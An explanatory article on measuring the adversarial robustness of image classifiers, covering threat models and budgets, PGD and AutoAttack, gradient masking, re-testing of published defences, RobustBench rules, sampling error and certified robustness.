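# Measuring the adversarial robustness of image classifiers, and what small benchmarks can show

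## What is an adversarial example, and what does a robustness score count?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the best-studied case, pictures, a person usually sees no difference that matters between the original and the altered copy, but a model that labelled the original correctly gives the copy another label. Adversarial robustness is a model's resistance to such alterations. Researchers measure it mainly on image classifiers, and mainly with four public collections of labelled pictures: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (tiny colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs).

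An image classifier is a function that takes the brightness values of a picture's pixels and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". A grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values, and a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072, because each colour pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Image files normally store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to get a value between 0 and 1. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute a probability for every class and return the class with the highest probability as the label. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers used in its calculations, until it correctly labels a large set of example pictures. Ordinary training does not check how the network labels pictures that differ very slightly from those examples.

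### The first reports

By 2004 researchers had described how spammers could slip past simple filters by adding harmless words to a message. For deep neural networks that classify images, the finding dates from 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the name "adversarial examples". They took an image $x$, a classifier $f$ and a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes the classifier answer $l$:

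$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l \ \text{ and } \ x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Here $m$ is the number of pixel values, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large network, so they approximated the solution with a standard optimisation routine. For every image they tried, the routine found an adversarial example nearly indistinguishable from the original. AlexNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, or less than two steps out of 255.

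Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, which made them hardly readable, yet a network still labelled 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. The changes also carried over to a network trained on different data, so the weakness could not be specific to one network or one training sample. When the team trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST and magnified the changes made against the first to a standard deviation of 0.1, the second mislabelled 43% of the altered digits, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

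A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Much of what a network computes is close to a weighted sum of its inputs, so many changes too small to notice can add up to a large one if they all push the sum the same way. Suppose an attacker moves each of $n$ pixel values by a small amount $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. If the weights have average absolute value $m$, the sum moves by $\epsilon m n$. With 3,072 values, weights of size 0.1 and a change of 8/255 in each value, the sum moves by about 9.6. If the attacker picked the directions at random, most of the changes would cancel and the sum would typically move by about 0.17.

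The same reasoning led to a fast, one-step attack. On MNIST, with each pixel value allowed to change by up to 0.25, the attack made one type of network misclassify 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The same type of network misclassified about 1% of unaltered digits.

### Threat models, norms and budgets

A claim that a classifier is robust means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be to cause any wrong label or one particular wrong label. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most send it images and see its outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a white-box attacker, following the old rule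 of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public.

Capabilities need a limit, since an unlimited attacker could simply replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. The usual limit is a perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$ (epsilon): the largest change allowed, as measured by a norm, which is a rule for giving a list of changes a single size. For a list of changes $\delta = (\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n)$ the two common norms are

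$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_n^2}$$

The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change.

The most common budget in the field is 8/255 in the l-infinity norm, about 0.031. On the 0-to-255 scale, every value may move by up to eight steps in either direction, as long as it stays on the scale:

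| Original value | Range allowed at 8/255 | One altered value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 to 11 | 11 | +8 |
| 120 | 112 to 128 | 112 | −8 |
| 200 | 192 to 208 | 205 | +5 |
| 251 | 243 to 255 | 255 | +4 |

For these four values, the l-infinity size of the change is 8/255. The l2 size is the square root of 64 + 64 + 25 + 16, divided by 255, which is 13/255 or about 0.051. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an l2 size of 1.74. The usual l2 budget on CIFAR-10 is only 0.5, enough to change every value by a little over 2/255, or a single value by 127/255. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, because the l-infinity budget permits a faint change everywhere and the l2 budget permits a strong change in a few places.

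The four datasets have these basic properties, with the l-infinity budget that most studies use on each:

| Dataset | Image size in pixels | Classes | Training images | Customary l-infinity budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 10 | 60,000 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 10 | 50,000 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32, colour | 100 | 50,000 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | varies, often resized to 256 × 256, colour | 1,000 | about 1.3 million | 4/255 |

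The ImageNet row describes the version used in a yearly recognition contest that began in 2010. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) recount the contest's history in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. The pictures come from the web and often show objects of several classes, so even a person would struggle to get close to a perfect score, according to *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012).

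Researchers choose budgets so that the correct label should stay the same after any allowed change. The MNIST budget of 0.3, or 76 steps out of 255, is much larger than the others, but the digits stay legible because they are almost pure black and white. A black value can rise no higher than 0.3, and a white one can fall no lower than 0.7. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may move each value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, which no classifier can label.

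A norm only roughly measures what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change many values by far more than 8/255, though people would still see the same picture. Carlini and colleagues accept that norm-based threat models are "highly limited" and do not match real attacks well, but defend them as precise enough to work on. Passing this narrow test does not show that a model would pass more realistic ones, but they add that a model that fails it will almost certainly fail those too.

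### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images, none of them seen in training, that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack with a stated budget. The attack may leave an image unchanged, so an image the classifier already gets wrong counts as a failure on both scores, and robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

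Ideally, a robustness score would give the share of images for which no allowed change can produce a wrong label. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the field's main public leaderboard, explain that nobody reports this figure because computing it exactly is intractable in general and NP-hard (in a class of very hard problems) even for networks with one layer. Researchers instead use an attack, a program that searches for an allowed change that makes the classifier mislabel a given test image. The image counts as a failure if the attack finds such a change and as a success otherwise, even though a better search might have found one. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper estimate of the true figure. Random sampling would be a much worse substitute for the exact computation. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a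 billion inputs, where a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a single failure.

A network's robustness score depends on the attack used to measure it. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At an l-infinity budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against a seven-step attack and 45.8% against a twenty-step attack. RobustBench limits the freedom to choose an attack by running AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, on every entry.

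A classifier without special training usually has a robust accuracy close to zero. Croce and colleagues list a standard CIFAR-10 model with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at an l2 budget of 0.5. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gathered the scores of the 186 RobustBench models trained on attacked images, the newest from 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model among them reached 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. Of 10,000 test images, it misclassified 640 before any attack, misclassified another 1,832 once they were attacked, and classified the remaining 7,528 correctly even under attack. The best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison, which was not designed for robustness, had a clean accuracy of 99.5%.

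The average model does much worse than the leader. Under AutoAttack in the l-infinity norm, Bunzel's mean scores were 87.5% clean and 53.4% robust on CIFAR-10, 66.6% and 32.1% on CIFAR-100, and 73.1% and 46.7% on ImageNet. We can't use these figures to rank the datasets by difficulty, because the perturbations allowed on ImageNet are half as large.

### Training against the attacker

All of Bunzel's 186 models come from some form of adversarial training, which means training a classifier on adversarial examples that the trainer keeps generating against it as it learns. Goodfellow and colleagues had a version in 2014. They gave clean and attacked digits equal weight in training, and the error rate under their one-step attack on MNIST, at a budget of 0.25, fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues then put the aim into one formula, which later work has largely kept. For a training set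 of $N$ images and an l-infinity budget $\epsilon$, it becomes:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

- $\theta$ stands for all the parameters of the network, the numbers that training can change.
- $x_i$ is the $i$-th training image and $y_i$ its correct label. The sum divided by $N$ is an average over the training set, which stands in for the average over all the images that the classifier is meant to handle.
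- $\delta_i$ is the change made to that image, and the condition under "max" keeps it within the budget, for instance $\epsilon = 8/255$.
- $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It is 0.11 when that probability is 90% and 2.3 when it is 10%.

In the inner part of the formula, the attacker picks the allowed change that makes the loss on an image as large as possible. In the outer part, the trainer picks the parameters that make the average of those worst-case losses as small as possible. In practice, a program attacks each image in a small batch, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss on the attacked images, and moves on to the next batch. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, this adjustment lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks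 do not quite meet its conditions, but Mądry and colleagues saw the loss fall steadily.

If the worst-case loss were tiny for every image, no allowed change could fool the network. Training doesn't guarantee this, because the attack it uses finds a bad change but not necessarily the worst one. The strength of that attack matters a great deal. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained only on one-step attacks with large budgets learned to handle the changes those attacks made but had no resistance to attacks of many steps. Network size also mattered. Some small networks that were accurate after ordinary training gave every image the same label when trained against the stronger attack.

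### Why small datasets became the standard test

A robustness test is slow because the attack runs separately on every image, and each step sends the image through the network again. Croce and colleagues timed AutoAttack on one fairly large CIFAR-10 model at 11.8 hours on a single graphics processor. They judged a full run on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the usual test set, infeasible, so their leaderboard attacks a fixed random sample of 5,000.

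Adversarial training takes even more computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured it in forward passes, where one forward pass runs an image through the network to get its output. An ordinary training step takes about three units, one for the forward pass and about two for working out how to adjust the parameters. The ten-step attack usually used on CIFAR-10 takes about 21 units by itself. The update that follows takes six, because their loss compares the network's outputs on the clean and attacked images. The total is about 27 units, nine times as much as an ordinary step.

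That multiple applies to every step of training, so it adds the most time where ordinary training is already slow. ImageNet has about 26 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, and at 256 by 256 each one has 64 times as many pixels. Researchers have done more work on the smaller datasets, where experiments take less compute. When Croce and colleagues described RobustBench, its l-infinity leaderboards held 63 models for CIFAR-10, 14 for CIFAR-100 and 6 for ImageNet. In 2026, Bunzel counted 98, 38 and 30.

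## How is robustness measured by attack, and why have scores so often been too high?

### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks in robustness tests are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), the many-step attack that Mądry and colleagues used both to train their networks and to test them. PGD uses the same loss as training, but it keeps the network's parameters fixed and changes the image to increase the loss. It uses the gradient, a list with one number per pixel value that measures how fast the loss rises as that value rises. One forward and one backward pass through the network produce the whole list.

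For an original image $x$ with correct label $y$, an l-infinity budget $\epsilon$ and a step size $\alpha$, each step is

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\left(x^{(k)} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y)\right)\right)$$

1. The attack starts at $x$ or at a random point within the budget.
2. It computes the gradient $\nabla_x L$ at the current picture.
3. It keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel value up or down by $\alpha$.
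4. The projection $P$ moves any value that has gone more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to the nearest allowed value. It also keeps every value between 0 and 1.
5. The attack repeats steps 2 to 4, often 100 times or more, and checks whether the label has changed.

Suppose a pixel value is 120 on the 0-to-255 scale, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. From a random start at 125, two upward steps take it to 127 and then 129, and the projection moves it back to 128. It stays there until the gradient changes sign. With an l2 budget, each step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole change to the image if its length exceeds $\epsilon$.

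### What a failed attack leaves open

A successful attack is easy to verify. Anyone can give the altered picture to the classifier, read off the wrong label and measure the change. A failed one proves nothing, which is why robust accuracy is only an upper estimate. PGD moves uphill from wherever it happens to be, so it can get stuck on a small peak of the loss while a higher one lies elsewhere within the budget. It can also fail because the steps are too long or too few. If a tester adds a second attack and counts an image as robust only when it survives both, the score can fall but never rise:

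$$\text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under both attacks} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under the first attack}$$

Only a mathematical proof can limit the true figure from below.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a defense whose measured accuracy fell from 48.4% to zero when the same networks were tested with stronger attacks. The defense was a group of networks trained to differ in their wrong answers, and the 48.4% was reported on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of 0.01. The original tests used only ten steps of PGD. Tripling the step size cut the accuracy to 26%. With 50 steps it was 20%, with 250 steps 10%, and with three attempts per image 7%. Tramèr and colleagues then switched to an attack that starts from a heavily altered, misclassified picture and works back towards the original. This cut the accuracy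 to 5%, and repeating the attack a few times cut it to zero.

### Gradient masking

Taking more steps does not help an attack if the gradient is useless. Gradient masking occurs when a model makes gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist. Something as trivial as the scale of a network's outputs can cause it.

Before a network computes probabilities, it gives each class a raw score, or logit. Suppose there are two classes, and a picture of a cat gets a logit of 5 for "cat" and 3 for "dog". The standard conversion gives "cat" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%. Now multiply every logit by 100. The higher score is still the higher score for every possible picture, so the network gives the same labels as before and has exactly the same adversarial examples. But the probability of "dog" is now $e^{-200}$, or about $10^{-87}$, which is too small for the usual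 32-bit number format. The computer rounds it to 0, and the probability of "cat" to 1. With $z_i$ for the logit and $p_i$ for the probability of class $i$, the gradient of the usual loss is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \nabla_x z_i$$

Every coefficient in this formula is now zero, so the gradient is zero. PGD therefore never leaves its starting point, which makes the network look almost perfectly robust.

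Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a real CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% clean accuracy. At an l-infinity budget of 0.031, the network's accuracy was 79.67% under a gradient attack on the usual loss, but 40.22% under their full set of attacks. Dividing the logits by a constant made the robustness estimate from ordinary PGD much more accurate. In this case, the network's designers had avoided the error and reported 43.17% accuracy under attack.

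Many defences mask gradients by design, whether or not their designers intend it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three mechanisms and a way around each:

- Some defences include an operation without a useful slope, such as rounding pixel values to a few levels. The attacker runs the defence as it is on the forward pass but substitutes a smooth approximation on the backward pass. If the defence only cleans up the picture slightly, the approximation can be to leave the picture unchanged.
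- Others transform the picture at random before classifying it, so that each gradient reflects one random draw. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws.
- A third group runs a long loop of computations on the picture, through which the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows without limit. The attacker searches over a different set of variables, chosen so that the loop leaves the resulting pictures unchanged.

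Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of a faulty attack: one-step attacks do better than many-step attacks, black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none, a much larger budget does not help the attacker, and an unlimited budget still leaves some images correctly classified. A properly working white-box attack should produce none of these results, because it has at least as much information and freedom as the weaker attack.

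*Keep It Real* (2025) gives a clear example in a defence that compresses each picture before classifying it. The classifier kept 78.84% accuracy under white-box PGD but only 48.76% under a black-box attack, although a white-box attacker has more information and should lower accuracy at least as much. Accuracy fell to 0.98% under an attack that used a substitute for the compression step when computing gradients. The absence of warning signs is weaker evidence than their presence. Researchers came to treat the five signs as a complete test, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can pass all five and still owe its score to masking.

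### Three rounds of re-testing

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. Independent researchers have repeatedly used such attacks on published defences, and most of the reported robustness scores have proved too high. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts an early round of this work, in which Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

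In 2018 Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, all claimed, without proof, to have high white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients. Their new attacks reduced four of the seven to 0% accuracy, two on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet. Two more fell to 5% and 9% on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of 0.031. The seventh kept 55% on MNIST, although Athalye and colleagues showed that the principle behind it offered no protection. The two defences without masked gradients both used forms of adversarial training. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, and the other kept 15% at 0.015.

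By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack by the defence's own designers. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition, and broke through all of them, though some kept part of their accuracy. These are five of their CIFAR-10 results, with l-infinity budgets:

| Defence | Budget | Accuracy in the original paper | Accuracy after the new attack |
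|---|---|---|---|
| Many networks combined through an error-correcting code | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| "k-winners-take-all", with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Deleting random pixels and rebuilding the picture, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50% | 32% |
| One adversarially trained detector per class | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |
| Blending the picture with other pictures | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |

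The error-correcting defence had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5. This was an obvious warning sign, because an attacker with that budget can make every picture the same grey, and any single label for that grey is right for only 10% of the CIFAR-10 test set. The score was too high because of a sequence of exponentials and logarithms that cancelled out mathematically but made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sequence and changed the loss, which cut the accuracy to below 20%. When they then targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn, with five random starts each, the accuracy fell below 5%.

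The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can change which outputs are kept, so the loss has many small, abrupt jumps. The gradient at one point describes the loss only between nearby jumps. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the picture, which smoothed out the jumps and revealed the overall slope.

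With the class detectors, the gradients were fine, but the designers' attack had the wrong objective. It was set up to raise the highest score among the wrong classes but did not account for the right class's score, which a wrong class must exceed to change the label. Raising every score by the same amount would therefore improve the attack's loss without changing the label. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time, and the accuracy fell by 18 points.

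Two of the defences in the table made adversarially trained networks less robust. The pixel-deleting defence kept 32%, but the same type of network kept over 40% with adversarial training alone. The k-winners-take-all network lost nearly all the robustness that adversarial training normally provides. If masking weakens the attack used in training, the network never learns to resist stronger ones.

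In the same year, Croce and Hein instead ran one fixed set of attacks, with no tuning, on models from 35 papers. Of 49 models that always give the same answer to the same picture, 48 scored lower than their papers had reported, and the other scored 0.03 points higher. Scores fell by more than 10 points for 13 models, and by more than 30 for 8 of those. One MNIST network fell from 64.25% to zero at an l-infinity budget of 0.3, and one CIFAR-10 network fell from 66.9% to 26.93% at 8/255. In nine tests on models with random components, every score fell, seven of them by more than 10 points.

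The public CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost only 3 percentage points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. Several later models with higher published scores proved less robust than this network. The best models in the comparison all used some form of adversarial training.

### AutoAttack

RobustBench runs AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's fixed set of four attacks, on every entry. An image counts as a failure if any of the four succeeds.

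The first is a version of PGD that sets its own step size, a setting that testers often choose badly. It starts with steps of twice the budget so that it can explore the whole allowed region. If, at a set checkpoint, fewer than 75% of recent steps have raised the loss or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best picture so far. The attack maximises the usual loss, so large logits can still make it fail.

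The second attack is the same search with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. In its basic form this loss is

$$\text{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. For logits of 5 for the correct class and 3 and 1 for two others, it is −2/4, or −0.5. After multiplication by 100 it is −200/400, which is the same, so the trick from the cat-and-dog example no longer works. The loss becomes positive only when the label is wrong. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.

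The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label instead of maximising a loss within the budget. Croce and Hein include it because it often works on models where masking stops PGD. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the scores that the model returns, not its gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that help and stops after 5,000 attempts.

The table shows the accuracy of five networks under each attack. Each network is named after the first author of the original paper or after the method. The l-infinity budgets are 8/255 for the first two networks, 0.031 for the next two and 0.3 for the MNIST network.

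| Network | PGD, usual loss | PGD, scale-free loss | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Pang, CIFAR-10 | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Atzmon, CIFAR-10 | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Mądry, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

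On the first network, the three gradient-based attacks agree closely, as expected when gradients are not masked. On the others, at least one attack does much worse than the best. Across all 49 models, the largest shortfall against the best single attack was 89 points for PGD with the usual loss, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and under 12 for PGD with the scale-free loss. Combining the attacks can give a lower score than any single attack, because different attacks succeed on different images.

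Square Attack was the strongest attack on eight of the nine MNIST networks and tied at zero on the ninth, although it uses less information than the other three attacks. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the scale-free PGD attack was usually the strongest. A testing method that works on one dataset can therefore give inflated scores on another.

A gradient-free attack is the standard remedy for gradient masking, according to *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), but it takes a lot of computation when there are many pixels to try. In the paper's ImageNet tests, where the attacker could change only 50 pixels, a random search did worse than a gradient attack on three of five models, by 9.8 points in one case.

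### RobustBench's rules

Croce and colleagues keep models off RobustBench if they expect AutoAttack to be unreliable on them. A model must meet three conditions:

- **Its gradients must not be zero in general.** This excludes defences that round their inputs, for example. Gradient attacks fail on such models, and attacks without gradients are usually weaker.
- **It must always give the same answer to the same picture.** Random components make gradients noisy and blur the meaning of robust accuracy. One randomised classifier that Tramèr and colleagues tested mislabelled unaltered pictures 5 to 10% of the time, so an attacker could simply submit the same picture until it failed.
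- **It must not run an optimisation loop when it classifies a picture.** Computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or very expensive.

The rules could exclude a defence that really works. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this bias but prefer it to a leaderboard full of inflated scores, and they say they will relax the rules if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded models.

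Later cases support the second condition. *Ensemble everything everywhere*, a defence from 2024, classifies a picture from several randomly altered copies, and its original evaluation reported high robustness under AutoAttack. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) plots the loss around a picture and shows that the surface is full of spikes but much smoother without the randomness. A stronger adaptive attack reduced the defence's accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100.

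Anyone who submits a model to RobustBench must have a public paper and share the trained network. The organisers then run AutoAttack themselves. If the designers have run AutoAttack but haven't shared the network, the organisers can list the model temporarily and mark it "unverified".

Even a model that meets all three conditions can get too high a score. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack had lowered the k-winners-take-all network's score by more than 10 points after the gradient attacks. They ran Square Attack again with 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. The original paper had reported 52.4%, so AutoAttack had exposed most of the error. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks, and the leaderboard flags the entry.

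The RobustBench organisers also invite outsiders to attack the listed models. A separate column gives the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest score from AutoAttack or any other evaluation. Its website describes standard and adaptive tests as complementary, because adaptive tests are time-consuming and cannot be standardised. For well-behaved models the two columns barely differ. The leading CIFAR-10 model in 2021 scored 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% in the second column, a difference of two images.

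### Can software design the adaptive attack?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy had worked on all thirteen defences they studied. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) now tests whether language-model agents can write attacks that break published image defences. The attacks are easy to score automatically, because a program only has to compute the classifier's accuracy on the attacked images. Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART* that the agent that did best on simplified exercises succeeded on 75% of them, but on only 13% of defences in their original research code. Another model succeeded on 54% and 21%. These results are for models available in 2025, and newer ones may do better.

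Talluri's software screens models for masked gradients before running attacks that need more compute. On CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, 92% of its alarms were correct. That figure does not measure how many masked models it misses, which is the more serious error for anyone relying on a score. Talluri also cites work showing that one popular variant of adversarial training can mask gradients under certain training settings, so even defences from a trusted family need such checks.

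### The CIFAR-10 record and its sampling error

As of July 2026, the highest CIFAR-10 score in Bunzel's survey of RobustBench was the 75.28% mentioned earlier, which a network called MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 achieved for an l-infinity budget of 8/255. MeanSparse, which is applied after adversarial training, replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself. This removes small variations that an attacker could exploit and reduces clean accuracy only slightly. It also sets the gradient to zero at those values, so an attack designed with this step in mind would be a useful check on the score.

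The score also depends on which pictures happen to be in the test set. If a model is robust on a share $p$ of all pictures of the same kind, its score on $n$ randomly chosen ones has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 75% on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images has a standard error of 0.43 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the interval for the record score runs from roughly 74.4% to 76.1%. On the 5,000 ImageNet images that RobustBench uses, a score of 71% has a standard error of 0.64 points and an interval of about 1.3 points each way. These intervals account only for the choice of images. A weak attack always makes the score too high, and testing more images does not reduce that error.

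Comparing two models requires a different calculation, because both face the same pictures. In 2021 the top two CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench scored 66.58% and 65.88%, a gap of 0.70 points or 70 images. If each had faced its own random sample, the standard error of the gap would be 0.67 points, and the lead could easily be luck. But some pictures are easy for both models and others are hard for both, and these cancel out of the comparison. Only the pictures on which exactly one model succeeds affect the gap. If the first model alone succeeds on $b$ pictures and the second alone on $c$, the gap is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is

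$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The same gap of 70 images can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how often the models disagree:

| Pictures on which exactly one model succeeds | Standard error of the gap | Gap divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (285 against 215) | 0.22 points | 3.1 |
| 2,000 (1,035 against 965) | 0.45 points | 1.6 |
| about 4,470 (if the models' failures were unrelated) | 0.67 points | 1.0 |

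With 500 disagreements, the first model is almost certainly better against this attack, but with 2,000 the result is unclear. Readers can't tell which case applies from the two percentages on a leaderboard. They would have to run the attack on both models and compare the results image by image, which is possible for the many networks that RobustBench offers for download.

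## What can be proved about a single classifier?

When an attack fails on an image, a better attack might still succeed. A certificate rules this out for one classifier and one image by proving that no change within the budget alters the label. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate.

### Bounds from both sides

For the same classifier, test images, norm and budget,

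$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 test images correctly. An attack breaks 250 of these, and a certification method proves 420 safe. The true robust accuracy then lies between 42% and 55%. The remaining 130 images are undecided, because a stronger attack might break some and a better proof method might show others are safe.

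Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, describe certificates as sound but not complete, meaning that a certified label is stable but an uncertified label may be stable too. Complete methods always determine whether a label is stable, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) reported in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that none had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values.

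Looser methods need less computation. One of them, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network, layer by layer. Suppose an l-infinity budget of 0.1 lets one pixel value $a$ range from 0.4 to 0.6 and another, $b$, from 0.2 to 0.4. The first layer computes $a-b$, which lies between 0 and 0.4, and $a+b$, which lies between 0.6 and 1. If the second layer adds these results, the method gives a range of 0.6 to 1.4. But the sum is $2a$, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The method's range is too wide because it treats the two results as independent, and the error grows as more layers follow.

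Training can make such bounds tighter. Adversarial training lowers the loss under an attack, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while certified training lowers an upper bound, such as the loss at the interval limits. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports that adversarially trained networks are hard to certify even when they resist attacks well. Networks trained only on tight bounds are easier to certify but label fewer unaltered images correctly, so the best recent methods combine the two kinds of loss.

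The certificates that work on ImageNet come mainly from two other methods, both for l2 budgets.

### Limiting how fast the output can change

The first method relies on a Lipschitz constant, a number $K$ that limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes:

$$|f(x') - f(x)| \;\le\; K\,\|x' - x\|_2 \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } x'$$

Let $f(x)$ be the network's score for "cat" minus its score for "dog". The label changes only if $f$ reaches zero. Moving the picture by an l2 distance of 1 changes $f$ by at most $K$, so an attacker has to move it by at least

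$$r = \frac{|f(x)|}{K}$$

With more than two classes, the tester compares the winning class with every other class and keeps the smallest radius. Suppose a picture scores 1.9 for "cat", 1.6 for "dog" and 0.2 for "truck", and each difference between two scores has a Lipschitz constant $K$ of 1. The margins are 0.3 and 1.7, so the safe radius is 0.3. This certifies the picture at a budget of 36/255, or about 0.14, but not at a budget of 1. Multiplying all the scores by 100 can make a gradient attack fail, but it doesn't change the certificate, because the margin becomes 30 and $K$ becomes 100, which still gives a radius of 0.3.

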